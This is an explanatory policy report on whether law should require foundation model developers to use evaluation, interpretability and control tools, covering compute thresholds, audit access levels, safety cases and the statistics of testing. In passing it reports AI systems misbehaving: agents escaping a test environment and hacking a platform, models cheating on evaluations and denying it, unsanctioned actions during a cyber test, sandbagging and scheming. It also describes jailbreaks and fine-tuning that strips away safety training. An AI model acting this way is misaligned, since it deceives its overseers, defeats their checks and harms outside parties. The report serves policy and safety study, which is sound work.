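# Whether the law should require interpretability, evaluation and control tools from foundation model developers

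## Foundation model developers and the tools in question

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from very broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models. Governments are deciding whether the companies that build the most capable ones should be legally required to test them, examine how they work inside, and restrict and monitor what they do. California and the European Union already impose some duties on these companies. People disagree about how much further the law should go and whether the tools are good enough for the law to require. Much of that disagreement arises because a foundation model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that its developers wrote.

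### How a model gets its behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a payroll program deducts the wrong tax, someone can find the line responsible and correct it. A foundation model also has code, but it is fairly short and mostly describes arithmetic. It turns the input into numbers, repeatedly multiplies them by large tables of other numbers, and turns the result back into text. The output depends on the numbers in the tables, called the model's parameters or weights. The research publisher Our World in Data defines them as the values a model keeps adjusting while it learns. A large model has many billions of parameters, and no person chooses any of them.

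Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text. At each point it outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then computes the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program adjusts the weights very slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to more text. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that this simple objective produces surprisingly broad capabilities, including translation, summarising, multi-step reasoning and completing computer code.

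The later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but not what the model learns from them. For example, if the task is to fix a bug and the score depends on whether the program passes its tests, a model can raise its score by fixing the bug or by altering the tests. The developer finds out which of these it learned by looking at what the trained model does.

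A regulator who obtained all of a company's source code would learn the model's architecture and training procedure, but not whether the model helps a stranger make a pathogen or deletes a customer's database. The regulator could not tell from the weights either, because they are a very long list of unlabeled numbers. The developer has the same problem, although it can run and probe the model as much as it likes. One of Anderljung and colleagues' main arguments for regulation is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and a developer can fail to notice them.

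### Which companies the laws cover

Few companies train the most advanced models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten companies in the United States do, and that each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for employees of AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies subject to Californian and EU rules, and Meta as subject to the EU rules. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also build advanced models. All of these companies are usually called frontier developers.

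A statute that listed foundation model developers by name would soon be out of date, so legislators most often use a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which the law applies. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25. Thirty thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations. SB 53's stricter tier of duties applies only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

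Compute is useful as a marker because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it in 2023 as an initial way to find models that could be dangerous. They added that regulators should refine the marker over time, because better data and algorithms can also produce leading performance.

That caveat has become the main problem. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. By contrast, the highest estimate Our World in Data reports for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two companies can therefore both advance the frontier while some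 of their models fall on opposite sides of California's threshold.

The legal effect depends on details that are still emerging. In a forum discussion the day after Kaplan's article, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26. If that inference is right, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because a single training run above that threshold is enough to qualify. However, the safety framework that SB 53 requires (a published account of how the developer assesses and manages severe risks) applies to the developer's "frontier models", so a very capable model below the threshold could escape duties that attach to individual models. A competitor that matched Anthropic's efficiency and never trained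 a model above the threshold could escape the frontier developer duties altogether.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had predicted this kind of problem with training-compute thresholds, using OpenAI's o1 as their example. Released in September 2024, o1 used reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It outperformed other leading models in mathematics and coding, and its answers improved the longer it ran. A threshold based only on training compute leaves out that running time. The smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

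They also showed that training compute is hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the work of a model that generates training data for another, whether a failed run counts twice if engineers restart it from a checkpoint, or how to treat a model below the threshold that uses a more efficient design discovered by a model above it. Each question has several defensible answers, different states may choose different ones, and a company near the threshold has a reason to prefer the answer that keeps it below. Outsiders can seldom check a company's count. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* draws on a database whose compilers estimate compute from details such as the hardware when a developer publishes no figure, but about half of the notable models in it still have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

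A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If that growth continued, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training runs would be a tenth of the size of the largest runs in about 19 months, and the law would gradually cover companies far from the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose defining coverage by the company, for instance by its yearly spending on AI research and development, and basing its duties on all of its activities. Spending does separate the largest developers from everyone else. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But money spent on computing also pays for serving customers, so a statute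 would have to say which costs count, and companies could dispute that definition just as they can dispute how to count operations. Revenue is easier to verify, though it misses a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. Compute still works as a rough filter for the very largest training runs, but after the December disclosure it is hard to defend as the only filter.

### Evaluation, interpretability and control

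Suppose a software company gives a coding agent access to its servers to speed up a slow database. A coding agent is a foundation model equipped with tools, so it can read files, run commands and work through a long task without a person directing each step. The same servers hold customer records, and someone has left an administrator's password in a configuration file. The company wants to know whether the agent will keep to its task. This worry is realistic, because in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) examines the episode as a test of SB 53.

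**Evaluation** means running the model and observing what it does. The company could build a copy of its servers with fake records and a planted password, set the agent a few hundred tasks, and count how often it uses the password. It could make some tasks impossible without the password, to see whether that pressure changes how often the agent uses it. Other evaluations measure what a model can do, or what it enables people to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of asking novices to carry out simulated steps towards a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without, and comparing their success rates.

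**Interpretability** means explaining a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. While the agent works, the model computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. Unlike the weights, activations change with each input. An analyst might look for a pattern in them that appears when the agent finds a password outside its task, then suppress the pattern to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does, the analyst has learned something about why the agent behaves as it does, which might apply to situations nobody tested. Ordinary customers lack the access this requires. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, lists activations among the things that evaluators may need to see.

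**Control** covers measures that limit or monitor what a model can do, so that safety does not depend on the model being well-intentioned. The company could give the agent an account that cannot open the customer records. It could also have a second model read every command before the server executes it, and require an employee's approval for any deletion. These measures don't show whether the agent would misuse the password, but they make misuse more difficult or more likely to be caught. AI developers face the same task with the agents they use internally, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well a company can oversee and interrupt what agents do on its systems.

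In practice the three families of tools overlap. A company that relies on a monitor has to test whether it catches anything, which is evaluation of a control measure. If a pattern that an analyst finds in the activations proves reliable, it can trigger an alarm while the agent is running, which makes interpretability part of control. The distinction still matters for lawmaking because the methods show very different things and may not be equally ready to be required by law.

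### What the policy question contains

"Should regulators mandate this?" sounds like a single question, and people who answer it differently are often answering different parts of it.

One part of the question is whether the law should require assurance at all. Assurance here means giving outsiders justified confidence in a claim through evidence that someone other than the claimant can check. The alternative is voluntary commitments, which Anderljung and colleagues thought unlikely to be sufficient. Even if the law does require assurance, how far the duty reaches is still an open question. For example, Pho reports that after the Hugging Face attack, California's position was that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

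Whether the law should name techniques is a separate matter. For the coding agent, a statute could require the developer to show that the agent does not use passwords outside its task, and leave the method open. Or it could prescribe a particular test or analysis of activations. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this arrangement as trusting companies to design their risk management while government bodies verify the results. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as a starting point on the grounds that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. California's government has since moved towards firmer requirements. In November 2026, the Governor's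 office published recommendations, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, that the state rather than the companies should set baseline standards. Those standards could still specify results without specifying methods, so the recommendations do not commit California to naming techniques.

A law could assign the checking to the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator or a government agency. Under the EU's Code, developers should bring in independent external evaluators for new frontier models, unless the models are similar to ones already judged safe. California's November recommendations call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to a law, signed that September, under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for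 safety risks.

A legislature can combine these choices freely and make them separately for each family of tools. It could require outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities, require developers only to disclose their control measures, and limit its interpretability provisions to guaranteeing evaluators access to a model's internals. Someone who thinks interpretability is too immature for a legal mandate could support all of that law.

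## What it takes to assure a claim about an AI model

A developer might state that its new model gives novices no material help in making a dangerous pathogen. Before anyone outside the company can rely on that statement, assurance requires a claim precise enough to be shown false, evidence that bears on it, an argument that connects the evidence to the claim, and a checker who can examine all of this and reject the claim. If any of these is missing, the public has to take the developer's word.

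The pathogen claim is still too vague to check. "The model" could mean the product customers use, with filters that block some questions and answers, or the same model with the filters off. A novice could be any member of the public or someone with a biology degree. The developer also has to state the baseline for comparison, usually what the same person could do with a search engine, and how large an improvement counts as material.

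The most direct evidence is a randomised version of the novice trial that the Frontier Model Forum describes. If 12 of 100 people complete the task with the model and 10 of 100 without it, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 points lower to 11 points higher. The developer could truthfully report that it found no significant difference. But if it had defined material help as an improvement of at least 5 points, the trial, though sound, would not support a claim that the model gives no material help, because the data also fit an improvement of 8 or 9 points.

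An honest assessor can still have no real chance to reject a developer's claim. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, judges independence partly by whether the developer controls which systems an inquiry covers, which questions the assessor may ask and what becomes public. Developers can also withhold information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. But Buck, of the research organisation Redwood Research, has pointed out that when the ratings project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible. If assessors instead give companies the benefit of the doubt, those with something to hide do better by staying silent.

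### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification and supervision

Bogen found that people sometimes use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" as synonyms and sometimes to mean quite different things. The differences matter in a statute because each activity would address a different question about the pathogen claim.

An evaluation measures something, such as how many novices complete a task with a model's help. Verification confirms or refutes a specific statement, such as a developer's claim that it ran its trial on the same model it later released. An audit systematically examines a company's records, practices, technology and claims, usually against a stated standard. It can include evaluations but covers more. For example, an evaluator might correctly report that the model gave novices no help, while an auditor discovers that the company approved the release before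 the results came in.

In certification, an outside body attests that a company, product or process meets a standard. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that audits under that standard check whether management processes exist. A customer can therefore infer from a certificate that the company has a procedure for assessing risk, but not what a given model can help a novice do. In accreditation, a national body confirms that a testing or certifying firm is competent and impartial. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) concluded that the market was not yet mature enough to benefit fully from accrediting AI assurance firms.

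Supervision is a continuing relationship between a company and a public authority that has power over it. The United States places inspectors inside nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions. A supervisor can demand new evidence at any time and order the company to act on it, whereas an auditor has only the powers that a contract or statute provides.

Specialists define "audit" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for a mostly retrospective check of results, and uses "assurance" for a constructive examination that also covers how a company builds its systems. Brundage and colleagues call both auditing. A bill that required an annual audit without defining the term could therefore mean either the narrower check or the broader examination.

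Buck also distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, generates facts when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities. It analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Buck suspects that outsiders should produce only a small part of the facts in a risk assessment, with companies reporting the rest, and finds it strange that *Frontier AI Auditing* and similar papers treat the two jobs as one. The jobs do seem to require different skills. Someone who can design a laboratory trial for novices may not be especially good at finding the weak step in a company's 200-page risk report, so a law that required both jobs might need two sets of people.

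### Why published information is not enough

A developer can't safely publish all the evidence on the pathogen claim. The full trial records would describe the steps of the task and where people went wrong. The prompts that got past the filters would be just as useful to someone with bad intentions. So the public gets a summary, typically in the system card (the report a developer releases with a model).

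A summary leaves out much of what a sceptical reader would need. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. System cards sometimes don't name the outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that a developer may report only the results it got with safeguards switched on. The model then looks less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards. Some models are never released to the public, so nobody outside the company can test them.

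Requiring companies to publish more would fix part of this, but some material has to stay confidential. Other industries usually handle this by having an auditor read the confidential material and publish a conclusion. Readers then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and they still can't inspect the reasons for the conclusion. Buck calls this arrangement "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult. Its reliability depends on how independent the auditor is and how much of the material the auditor can see.

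### What different kinds of access make checkable

Most outside evaluators have black-box access, meaning they can send a model queries and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (January 2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that this was too little. At the time, the known voluntary audits of leading models relied mainly on such access. Their central point was that a finite set of queries can reveal a failure but cannot prove that there are none. Queries also don't reveal which component produced an answer. If the model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, a filter may have blocked the question, training may have taught the model to refuse, or the model may lack the knowledge. Only the last of these would still protect the public if someone stole the model and ran it without filters. A developer that knows the test questions can also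 correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

White-box access lets an auditor see a model's weights, activations and gradients. Gradients show how the output would shift if each internal number changed slightly, and an auditor can use them to search for inputs that break the safeguards far more efficiently than by trial and error. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model, whose internals they could see, and then transferring them. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning is probably the most valuable test available for the pathogen claim, because a model that still can't help after an auditor has trained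 the refusals out of it probably lacks the knowledge.

Company records and staff interviews can settle questions that testing the model cannot. Training data may show whether the developer removed material on dangerous pathogens, and internal test reports may contradict the published ones. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff about how the company makes decisions in practice. An interviewer could ask who approved the release, what evidence they had at the time and whether anyone objected.

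There is still a good case for querying models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the results reflect how the actual system behaves and the method works on any design. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view. An auditor who had every training record but could not query the model would have only the developer's description of it. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. That is plausible, because source code reveals little about what a model has learned, but it is not an argument against access to weights and activations.

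Companies' main objection to deeper access is that secrets or the model itself might leak. Casper and colleagues proposed that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in secure rooms on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have since tested software that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

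Evaluators' access to commercial models has improved but is still limited. Charnock and colleagues report that some evaluators can now read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to define it, from queries with minimal information up to full internals with comprehensive records. A voluntary standard called AEF-1, from a group of evaluators, sets minimum conditions for access to systems, data and documents. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require access to the development process, the code or the people who built the system.

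Researchers do not even agree on how to label types of access. Charnock and colleagues class logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token, as grey-box access, meaning partial access to internals. Brundage and colleagues include logits at their lowest level, alongside black-box queries. A legislature would do better to list what auditors must be able to see than to write a label such as "grey-box" into a statute.

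### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. The writer starts with the overall claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. The writer also has to state the assumptions, so that a reviewer can identify any that fail.

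A developer could support the pathogen claim in one of two ways. It could argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help, even without safeguards. That requires evidence that the trial covered the hard steps of the task and that the testers drew out everything the model could do. Alternatively, the developer could concede that the model has the knowledge and argue that the safeguards prevent it from helping. That requires evidence that the filters catch nearly every attempt, that staff notice persistent users, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters. The second argument therefore depends heavily on the company's computer security, which a test of the model would not cover.

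A claim about a model and the argument for it apply only to the stated use. For example, an argument about a filtered public app does not cover a version that customers can fine-tune or an unfiltered version that the company's own staff use.

The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the case and chooses the evidence, and a well-organised document can make a weakly supported assumption look well supported. Outsiders have begun to review real cases. Buck lists an external review of a Google DeepMind case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. According to Bodkin and colleagues, researchers have set out how a developer might argue that control measures make it acceptable to deploy a powerful model that has bad intentions, but nobody has demonstrated such a case.

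### Four levels of assurance

How much confidence an audit deserves depends largely on what the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues use this idea to define four AI Assurance Levels. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
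| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; the full safety case; samples of logs and training data; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | The internals of every model; all training data; any system, process or decision the auditor asks about | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
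| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections | Well-studied cryptography, and that nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, while the upper two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception. Higher levels also reduce what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. For example, a flagship product may be well protected while a riskier model runs internally, or engineers may loosen a filter the week after the audit.

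At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and those with more access mostly assessed a single model at one point before its release. They describe level 1 as "the peak of current practices in AI" and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits, though so limited an exercise would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practicable by the middle of the year.

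Level 2 requires qualified auditors, time before a release and the company's willingness to open its files, all of which are harder to get than the money. One million dollars is a very small sum for companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

Levels 3 and 4 also face technical obstacles. To give high assurance about a whole company, an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, but an employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Compute accounting is a partial remedy. The auditor compares the work that the company's chips could have done with the training runs it has declared, and the difference limits how large a hidden model could be. Methods for proving how chips were used are still immature. Confidentiality is another obstacle because the records that would convince a sceptic are often the ones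 a company most needs to protect. Cryptographers can prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, but the calculations are still too slow for the largest models. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

### The pathogen claim at each level

At level 1, an outside team spends three weeks asking several versions of the model its own secret questions about the pathogen, with the filters on and off. It also reads the company's summary of the novice trial. If it finds nothing alarming, the team can report that it found no evidence of material help within that time and with that access. A more skilled tester might still get more help from the model. The company may also have run its trial on an earlier, weaker version, and the team would have only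 a written assurance that it had not.

A level 2 auditor would get the trial's raw data and could check whether the company dropped inconvenient participants or changed its definition of success halfway through. The auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and look at the model's internals for signs of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The auditor would also use interviews to find out whether the trial influenced the decision to release, and compare statistical signatures of the tested and released models to confirm that they match. These checks would expose most careless or selective reporting, but not a second, unfiltered model that the company never mentioned or a problem in records outside the sample.

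At level 3, the second model would be hard to hide because the auditor could examine every model and follow each large training run as it happened. If the company later connected the model to a tool that designs DNA sequences, the earlier finding would lapse until someone repeated the tests. A company determined to cheat could still tamper with the monitoring.

Level 4 auditors would assume that the company will try to deceive them. They would rely on records that no one can alter undetected, inspect data centres without warning and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. They could then be close to certain that the company had tested the right model, reported every result and withheld nothing.

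The claim could still be false. The novices in the trial may have had two weeks and little motivation, while a real group might have a year. After the audit ends, someone may discover a better way to prompt the model. Scrutinizing the company more closely does little to solve either problem, because both arise from the difficulty of measuring what a model enables people to do.

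## Evaluation: what tests can and cannot show

Evaluators test narrow questions, such as whether a model can break into one simulated network this week. They use the results to infer what a stranger could do with the model over the coming year, because they cannot measure that risk directly. This inference takes several steps, and a law that simply required "testing" would let the developer decide how carefully to take each one.

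### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation for a severe risk begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it, and where an AI model would help. For example, a threat model might describe a criminal group that wants to shut down a hospital's computers but has no specialist hackers. The evaluator would then test whether the AI model can get from one hacked laptop to the hospital's servers unaided, because if it can, it could replace the missing specialists. The evaluator can ignore how much the AI model knows about the history of computer viruses.

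The evaluator next designs a task that stands in for the hard part of the route. A multiple-choice quiz takes little effort to run and repeat, but a model can answer correctly and still be of little use in practice. Realistic tasks take longer to build and run, so evaluators can run fewer of them before a release.

Then the evaluator tries to draw out everything the model can do, a step known as elicitation. This means giving the model suitable tools, enough running time and several attempts, refining the prompts, and usually switching off the safeguards. If elicitation is weak, a capable model gets a low score that looks the same as that of a model without the ability.

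Scoring a test can require human judgment. In a typical cyber test, the model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, and a program checks the string. A model can pass this check by finding the answer online or attacking the scoring software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked had attempted to cheat in some runs. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable. They often failed to acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, which slows the evaluation. Cheating also significantly affected a METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

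The evaluator compares the result with a threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability includes a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Nobody can responsibly let a model attack many real critical systems, so someone has to judge whether results on imitations are close enough to results on real ones. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the Critical level. The standard of proof matters as much as the threshold, because the same results can lead to opposite decisions depending on whether a rule applies when a developer cannot rule out a capability or only when someone has demonstrated it.

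The last step is to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards, limit it to selected users or hold it back. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, follows roughly this order. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it has separate parts on threat modelling, assessment against capability levels, outside testing, and evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A separate chapter covers tests of the safeguards against misuse.

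### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries hard to make it succeed. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI on one such test and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it towards harm. The question about the coding agent and the administrator's password calls for this kind of test. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to help assess whether GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. Behaviour tests need ordinary working conditions, because a tester who pushed the model to misbehave would not be measuring what it tends to do without that pressure.

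A safeguard test measures whether protections hold against someone trying to get past them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance may differ, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk. Still, the effect of repeated attempts makes a refusal rate a poor legal standard by itself.

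A developer could support the pathogen claim with a capability test or a safeguard test. A behaviour test would add little, because good behaviour in ordinary use offers little protection against a user who intends to cause harm.

Capability tests sometimes produce evidence about behaviour by accident. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. A law that required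 more tests of this sort would also have to require secure places to run them. If the law had made releases depend on AISI's tests, the pause could have delayed models that had nothing to do with the incident.

### The company-network test

AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path that its staff had planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new network had no planted path. The models had to find their own way in, without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

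| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the capability exists. They put the 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 78% on this network and under these conditions. The cost is also low enough that a criminal group could afford to try many times.

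The test conditions limit what the results show about real companies. AISI tested a pre-release version with the cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Defenders at a real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. All 12 runs also used the same network, so they measure how reliably the model beats Zero Energy and give much less evidence of how many other networks it could beat.

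GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the other models' successes, because better prompts, more time or a slightly newer version might have changed the outcome. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on an earlier AISI network, where the previous version had succeeded in 3. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the new version was better on that network. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that wide would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the new version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network that no model had beaten before, which is a good reason to test again when a model changes.

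### The novice trial

In biology, the closest thing to direct evidence is a randomised trial in a working laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

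In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives and safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main outcome measured was whether a participant succeeded in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

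Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI models cutting a novice's chances of success by three quarters or more than doubling them. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

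Other results suggest modest help. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Pooling the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

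The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not let most novices complete this work in eight weeks. It also suggests that high benchmark scores don't guarantee useful laboratory advice. Leading models outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory they often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The trial does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same models, or what a novice could do with the models of December 2026. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last session. A law that required a trial like this before every release would either delay releases by months or rely on results from older models.

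### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Most safety claims depend on something not happening. Suppose the developer of the coding agent gives it 300 test tasks, each with a password within reach, and the agent never uses one. If the agent's true rate of misuse is *p*, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

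(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 1% with 300 clean trials. If customers ran the agent 100,000 times a day in similar situations, the test result would be compatible with up to 1,000 misuses a day.

The bound shrinks slowly as trials are added. Even if all of the more than 54,000 tasks in OpenAI's simulation had run without a failure, the bound would be about 1 in 18,000. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks takes 3 million trials without one. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those trials would cost about $500 million. Testing can therefore put a useful bound on the rate of frequent failures, but for long tasks it can hardly ever show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough.

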